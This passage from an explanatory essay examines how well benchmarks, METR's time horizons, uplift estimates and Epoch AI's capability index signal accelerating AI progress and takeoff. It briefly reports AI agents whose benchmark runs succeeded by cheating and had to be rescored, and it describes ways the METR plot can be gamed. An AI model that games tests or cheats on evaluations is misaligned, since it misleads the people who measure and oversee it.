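The timing also counts against ARC-AGI-3 as a leading indicator. According to METR's evidence, Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, before the test existed. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, only a few weeks after leading models had scored under 1% on the test. Even if the true uplift was smaller, it did not depend on the skill that ARC-AGI-3 measures. The test was therefore a lagging indicator of that acceleration. The two ARC-AGI-2 scores are too far apart in time to show whether performance on that test rose before the acceleration began.

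### Training toward the test

A company can raise a model's score by preparing it for a particular kind of question. Luong and Lockhart write that for the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, along with a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The model still had to solve new problems, so the medal was genuine, but it didn't show that the model had improved as much at everything else.

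A worse fault is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used tests. Christiano's terms ruled it out because they required the AI to exist before the contest. When traders on the Manifold market asked whether a 2025 model could win on the 2024 problems, he confirmed that it could not.

AI companies can work to raise a benchmark score and still fall short of forecasts. According to Epoch AI, some of their employees have the job of raising results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the 88% that forecasters had expected.

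Companies also choose when to publish. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra points out that a company could keep its best model private and release products only slightly better than its rivals'. The feedback loop might then be well under way before any public score moved. She would like companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would also let readers calculate rates of improvement, because the time between scores would no longer depend on a company's marketing plans.

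### Scores and real work

Some newer tests use real jobs instead of puzzles. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

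A sixteenfold rise does not mean that the models became sixteen times as capable. One serious flaw can make a whole project fail, so small gains in reliability compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 70% of the time, it completes 3% of projects without an error. At 92% per step, it completes 43%.

Revenue rose before the index did. Epoch AI calculates that the combined annual revenue of the leading American AI startups grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, while the best agent failed at nearly all of the projects. Customers evidently pay for help with parts of a job long before AI can do all of it. A rise in the index might still precede a later event, such as companies replacing freelancers altogether. That possibility remains untested, because as of October 2026 Todd saw no large effects of AI on employment or total output.

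In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its staff had needed done and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

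The trial covered one organization's tasks, and graders who know how their colleagues do things may mark down work that is merely different. But such bias is hard to credit for a 17-point difference between models that score the same on benchmarks. Cotra attributes such gaps to benchmark tasks being clean and self-contained, while real work is messy and open-ended. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research, whose tasks give quick feedback and, unlike real AI research, involve little parallel work and no sprawling code.

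### From contest problems to open problems

Mathematics is the field in which milestones have come fastest.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal score at the Olympiad, with human translation of the problems |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score under the students' time limit |
| December 2025 | About 40% on FrontierMath |
| Earlier in 2026 | Solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős, some close to results already in print |
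| September 2026 | 94% on FrontierMath, and a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a $1 million prize |
| October 2026 | Hundreds more open problems solved |

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts the problems that mathematicians and AI have resolved from a list of the 100 most-discussed open problems. They resolved 32 in the latest six months, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. That is about sixteen times the annual rate of the previous record year, which had four. This count measures a rate, unlike a medal, but the rate can't stay that high for long because the list has only 100 problems.

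Contest scores did rise early in this case, with the Olympiad gold medal coming fourteen months before the Millennium Prize solution, but experts who knew about the medal disagreed about what it meant. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions in August and September of that year. Optimistic respondents cited the Olympiad and FrontierMath as signs of growing mathematical ability. One skeptical mathematician objected that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career. The typical expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

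Several panelists kept their early forecasts low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. But other forecasts that didn't depend on this rule were further off. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date was about 2054.

The medal was therefore a leading indicator of research mathematics, and the skeptics' distinction between known and new techniques mattered less than they thought. But one success is not enough to establish a typical lead time.

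### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with results more systematically. It scores the 2022 tournament, which had 169 experts and superforecasters. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
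| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the report noted that a 33% score meant solving five of fifteen problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

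Forecasts that are repeatedly too low don't by themselves show that AI is accelerating. A forecaster who expects ten points of progress a year will be too low every year if the true rate is a steady twenty. If progress is accelerating, even forecasts that extrapolate the latest rate will be too low. For the two hypothetical laboratories described at the start, last year's gain predicts A's next gain exactly but is always four points too low for B's.

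Simple extrapolation has in fact done well. Across all 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that continued the current trend, the Forecasting Research Institute found. A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, most of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, came out fairly even:

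| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI suspects that some people underestimated Cybench scores because they had not extrapolated existing trends and because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The same people underestimated AI revenue by almost half. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. So underestimation is common among different kinds of forecasters, but not universal.

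Forecasts for 2026 were further off. In August 2025 Todd expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of his panel expected less. He attributes most of his errors to the 2024 speedup in progress continuing, rather than to new acceleration. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the speedup would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, so his record fits either a continuing trend or a new acceleration. Misses on several tests do little to show which happened, because one new model can beat forecasts on many tests at once.

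Accuracy on benchmark forecasts doesn't show who is right about takeoff, either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks from AI.

### Does mathematics preview AI research?

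Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI that works tirelessly through thousands of modest ideas would be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and have needed little new theory to find them.

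He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Others had already seen that its central mechanism, attention, could help process long texts and spread training over many chips. An AI researcher he knows believes somebody could have combined these ideas two years earlier. If so, there may be other undiscovered combinations of known ideas that AI could find.

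Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concedes that AI's successes lean toward tasks like finding counterexamples, but this concession goes too far. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

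Ord's objection has more force in AI research than Patel allows, because someone has to decide which ideas to test on scarce chips. In Epoch AI's trial, models were weak at closely related judgments, such as which findings matter and whether their own work is any good. Checking an idea also takes far more resources in AI research than in formal mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof easily and with certainty, but an idea about training needs an experiment, and an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one.

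Mathematics also lacks the feedback that a fast takeoff depends on, because a new theorem rarely makes the next model better at proving theorems. The surge of 2026 came from general improvements to models. It shows how quickly a field can change once AI becomes good at it, but not whether advances in AI research can keep leading to further advances.

The analogy yields a rough, testable prediction. Like the Olympiad's problems, RE-Bench's are short, well defined and easy to score, and AI passed the benchmark's human expert baseline by the end of 2025. If AI research followed mathematics with the same fourteen-month lag, AI would make major discoveries about how to train models in early 2027. If those discoveries took several years longer, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view.

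## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon should in principle avoid saturation, because it measures models in human working time, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in March 2025. METR's chart of horizons against release dates soon became the most famous chart in AI, and for about a year it was the main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

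### From human times to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after six, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own checks of the task.

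METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs that succeeded by cheating and rescore them. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here gives the probability of success at each task length. It is equivalent to

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

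Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of six lengths, which makes 60 runs per length.

| Task length | Successful runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 54 of 60 | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 47 of 60 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 41 of 60 | 68% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19 of 60 | 32% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 of 60 | 20% | 20% |

The best-fitting curve has a 50% horizon, h, of two hours and a slope, k, of about 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is therefore 30 minutes. Real curves can be flatter. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's figures in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

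A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its paid testers to new hires because they start each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

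### A trend that sped up

The time a task takes people was a good predictor of whether a model would complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but completed fewer than one in ten tasks that take people more than about four hours. From 2019 to March 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

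The doubling time seemed to have shortened in 2024, though the evidence came from only a few models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, again showed the faster trend, with the horizon doubling roughly every four months since 2024, or about eightfold growth a year.

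The faster trend, a 3.5-month doubling time that METR had tentatively estimated from models since 2024, has passed one out-of-sample test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Nine months later, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of 2.4 hours, and a 3.5-month doubling time would have produced one of 5.9 hours. METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at about five hours.

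The doubling time is also less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for such errors. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. It could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The longest tasks would then seem too short, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

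However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as their length multiplies. It finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models were in this easier range when the trend sped up in 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes that May), which could explain part of the acceleration. It cannot explain the pace of 2025, when the longest horizon rose from one hour to about five, because that increase was entirely above the easier range.

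*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so any claim about acceleration depends on the choice of vertical axis. The 2024 speed-up also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but both measures could share the same distortion. The objection is a good reason to be wary of small changes in doubling time, but it is less convincing against a large change that persists over very different task lengths.

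### What a doubling time can reveal about takeoff

A steady doubling time is compatible with both a slow and a fast takeoff. If the horizon doubles every four months until AI can replace human AI researchers, superintelligence might then take six months or twenty years, depending on whether better software keeps yielding enough further improvements. The chart up to that point would be the same in both cases, so its likelihood ratio between fast and slow takeoff would be close to 1. A steady trend can still support a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, provided that someone knows which horizon the milestone requires.

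Changes in the doubling time are more informative, because doublings should come closer together if AI is speeding up AI research. But a shorter doubling time can be a false alarm. The drop in 2024 came too early to be the start of the software feedback loop, since even in February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for correct results. Companies had been spending little on it, so they could increase that spending very quickly. Once it took up a large share of their computing budgets, it could grow only as fast as the budgets did. Some forecasters therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

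Anthropic's acceleration, which METR dates to late 2025, should have been a better test, but by then horizon estimates had become too imprecise to detect it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from five. That implies a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon were exactly five hours, the data would be consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a doubling every three weeks.

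### Whether the curve should bend upward

Forecasters disagree about whether doublings should get faster even without AI's help in research. In *Timelines Forecast*, the basis for the dates in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

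The difference is enormous in the long run. They took 4.5 months as the current doubling time. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. Starting from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two assumptions give these waiting times:

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Wait if doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
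|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. AI would reach the two ends of that interval more than five years apart if the doubling time stayed constant, but only about a year apart if it kept shrinking. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which could not be determined from METR's data.

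The main argument for an upward bend in the trend is that the skills needed for long tasks carry over to even longer ones. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require new abilities. Also, if AI ever matches people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite by definition, which it could never reach with a constant doubling time. But Lifland and Jurkovic admit that AI has so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do, so human experience may be a poor guide. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. However, those data only include horizons up to about an hour, and the argument for a bend mostly concerns tasks of weeks or more.

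Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that longer tasks are easier to divide among workers. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour bug fix, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others by handing out pieces of a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

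If Cotra's argument is even partly right, tasks would stop getting harder beyond a certain length, and the horizon could jump from weeks to years without AI progress speeding up. The jump would look like a takeoff but would largely result from measuring progress in task length. An upward bend in the horizon would therefore be evidence of a fast takeoff only if other measures bent upward at the same time.

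### When the tasks ran out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A horizon well beyond that range depends on a few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten eight-hour ones, and the odds of success again halve whenever task length doubles. If the fit follows the success rate on those ten tasks, the horizon changes as follows:

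| Eight-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 12 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 19 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 32 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 72 hours |

At a doubling time of four months, solving a ninth task would look like nearly five months of progress.

The real suite also had few long tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. METR had no measured human times for many of these tasks. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

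Having few tasks also makes an indicator easier to move. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks, mainly cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, in the range that mattered most for the leading models it considered. Getting one or two more of them right could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. A company could achieve this without cheating. OpenAI had openly focused on these skills in its Codex coding models, so their horizons could rise faster than their ability at other work.

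METR tried to extend the range of task lengths it measures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones that resemble parts of AI research. The update covers public models and reports an index called MCI alongside the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

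One judgment task was to design a new test of AI that METR's researchers could use. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Long horizons are hard to measure. Paying many experts to spend weeks on the same task is slow and expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take. Long tasks also tend to produce results that can't be scored automatically. When people score them, they may give a verdict such as "borderline above the bar," which shows improvement but not how fast it is happening. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious gap because choosing a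 research direction is one of these tasks, and the feedback loop depends on how well AI can do it.

### Benchmark tasks and company work

AI companies have begun to publish time horizons for their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with horizons he extrapolates from the trend in METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons on the path in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

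Lifland had expected a gap of this kind. In the April 2025 forecast, he guessed that automating an AI company's coding would require a six-month horizon on real work but a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, a ratio of 20. Part of the gap may also arise because an employee who knows a project needs less time for a given job than METR's testers would, so the same job counts as a shorter task when its length is based on the employee's time. Naam estimated the horizons in his comparison from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR has no reliable measurements in this range.

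His finding that the gap is growing is more important. A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, real work would follow the same path as the benchmark about 20 months later. But between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, rapid doublings on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how fast AI is taking over research. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that the gap is growing, especially since employees may give AI harder jobs as it improves.

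### How predictions of the horizon have done

The upward-bending line in *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025. In the discussion that tdo started, one commenter noted in August 2025 that the line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. By mid-January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was five hours, for Opus 4.5. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for GPT-5, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was a little under an hour, so the line was too high by a factor of about four. Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but it was 2 hours 17 minutes that month.

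Predictions for 2026, by contrast, were too low. On January 14, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she adjusted upward because the recent pace might be faster. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she no longer thought it very plausible that agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess for the horizon to more than 100 hours.

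No reliable measurement exists to score either forecast, but a rough check is possible. If the February horizon was 12 hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach 32 hours by December, inside Cotra's original range. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 68 hours, well above that range. The January forecast therefore looks too low unless progress slowed a great deal, and nothing else suggests it did. Cotra gave the old trend substantial weight after a faster one had lasted two years, which is much the same mistake Todd made with FrontierMath.

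In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both estimates assumed that METR would still be reporting something comparable. The staff thought this was only about 60% likely, mainly because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

### A forecasting group changes its indicator

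The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts since *AI 2027*, so readers can follow both its dates and its reasons for changing them.

| Published | Main evidence | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time horizon and RE-Bench | Superhuman coder | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Time horizon, in a new model | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
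| Early 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Mid-2026 | Uplift, with revenue and time horizon | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

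The first forecasts depended heavily on details of the models. In April 2025, Lifland's median from the time-horizon model alone was 2027, and corrections in May moved it to 2029. In December the group acknowledged an error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which had shifted one model's median by about nine months.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because Time Horizon 1.1 showed a faster trend and new models were keeping up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone would make his forecast about six months earlier. That change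 came from interpreting the indicator differently, since METR's chart doesn't show what horizon an automated coder needs.

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group had called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." By mid-2026 the group gave more weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, and disagreement about how the trend bends could produce very different forecast dates.

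The new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, as in the group's fuller model, adds only three and a half months, whereas Lifland's range of possible horizons produced a gap of more than five years.

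The target value for uplift is clearer than the one for the time horizon, but its current value is less certain. Kokotajlo thought that current uplift could be as low as about 1.04, and the same calculation then gives 44 months instead of 21. METR also measures horizons on published models with a known method, whereas estimates of uplift rely heavily on employees' reports about their own work.

The group's third method was to fit revenue to capability and extrapolate. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date for an automated coder, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs to each method by judgment and all three relied on the same model of how capability would grow.

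The November forecast relied on another kind of evidence, METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revision was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspected that people were correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph.

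With each change, the group measured something closer to what matters for takeoff. A time horizon measures how well AI does certain tasks, uplift measures how much it helps the people who build AI, and the pace of progress shows whether that help is having an effect. But the changes also make the group's estimates hard to compare over time. In early 2026 the group judged that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and in mid-2026 at 70% to 90%. In November it put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier figures combined many kinds of prediction and the last covered only one, so they do not show that events overtook the scenario between summer and autumn.

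When the Conference Board replaced money supply in its leading index, economists could run the old and new versions on the same months and compare their errors. The AI Futures Project could make a similar comparison possible by continuing to publish its time-horizon model's predictions. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell whether later forecasts improved because the new indicators were better or because the event was closer.

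## Combined capability scores and changes in their trend

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts because a combined capability score showed acceleration at Anthropic. A single benchmark can usually track the leading models for only a year or two before they saturate it. A combined score measures gains on old, easy tests and new, hard ones in the same units. Forecasters can then compare the pace of progress in different years, provided that a unit means the same thing throughout.

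### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts a method that exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

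Here are four hypothetical models and two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.11, so every ten-point increase in capability triples the odds of a right answer.

| Model | Capability | Easier benchmark (D = 130) | Harder benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 130 | 50% | 10% |
| X | 140 | 75% | 25% |
| Y | 150 | 90% | 50% |
| Z | 160 | 96% | 75% |

The software starts with only the percentages. Models X and Y have informative scores on both tests, and comparing those scores shows how much harder the second test is. A later model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the same scale.

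Because the percentages don't determine the size of a point, Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. This choice cannot create a false acceleration, because changing the size of a point multiplies every year's gain by the same factor.

The slopes can create a change in trend. Suppose a fifth model scores 90% on the harder benchmark, where Z scored 75%. With a slope of 0.11, the fifth model is ten points ahead of Z. If the slope were twice as steep, it would be only five points ahead. The easier benchmark could hardly show which slope is right, since both models get nearly everything right on it. The newest benchmarks have the least certain slopes, because few models have done well on them, and they also matter most for measuring recent progress.

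For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) penalized extreme slopes so that 95% fell within a factor of ten of the median, which still lets them vary widely. The S-shaped curve is itself an assumption. Stretching the top of the scale and bending every benchmark's curve to match would fit the same percentages equally well, but would make recent progress look faster.

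### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI used four measures to check whether progress had sped up:

- the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line
- the mathematics index, built from FrontierMath and several sets of contest problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

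Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Two allowed for a sudden change. The first of these used one line for reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another line for all other models. The second used a single line that bends at one date. The other five curves allowed progress to speed up gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

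In-sample tests favor flexible curves, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, which was June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the curve's prediction errors on later models. Then it added one more data point and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to focus on errors over the following six months.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others had. The finding held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, including one meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. In a separate analysis of record scores, Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, when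 its growth rate increased by 90%. The time horizon's growth rate increased by 40% in October 2024.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have done the most reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speedup may be less general than it looks.

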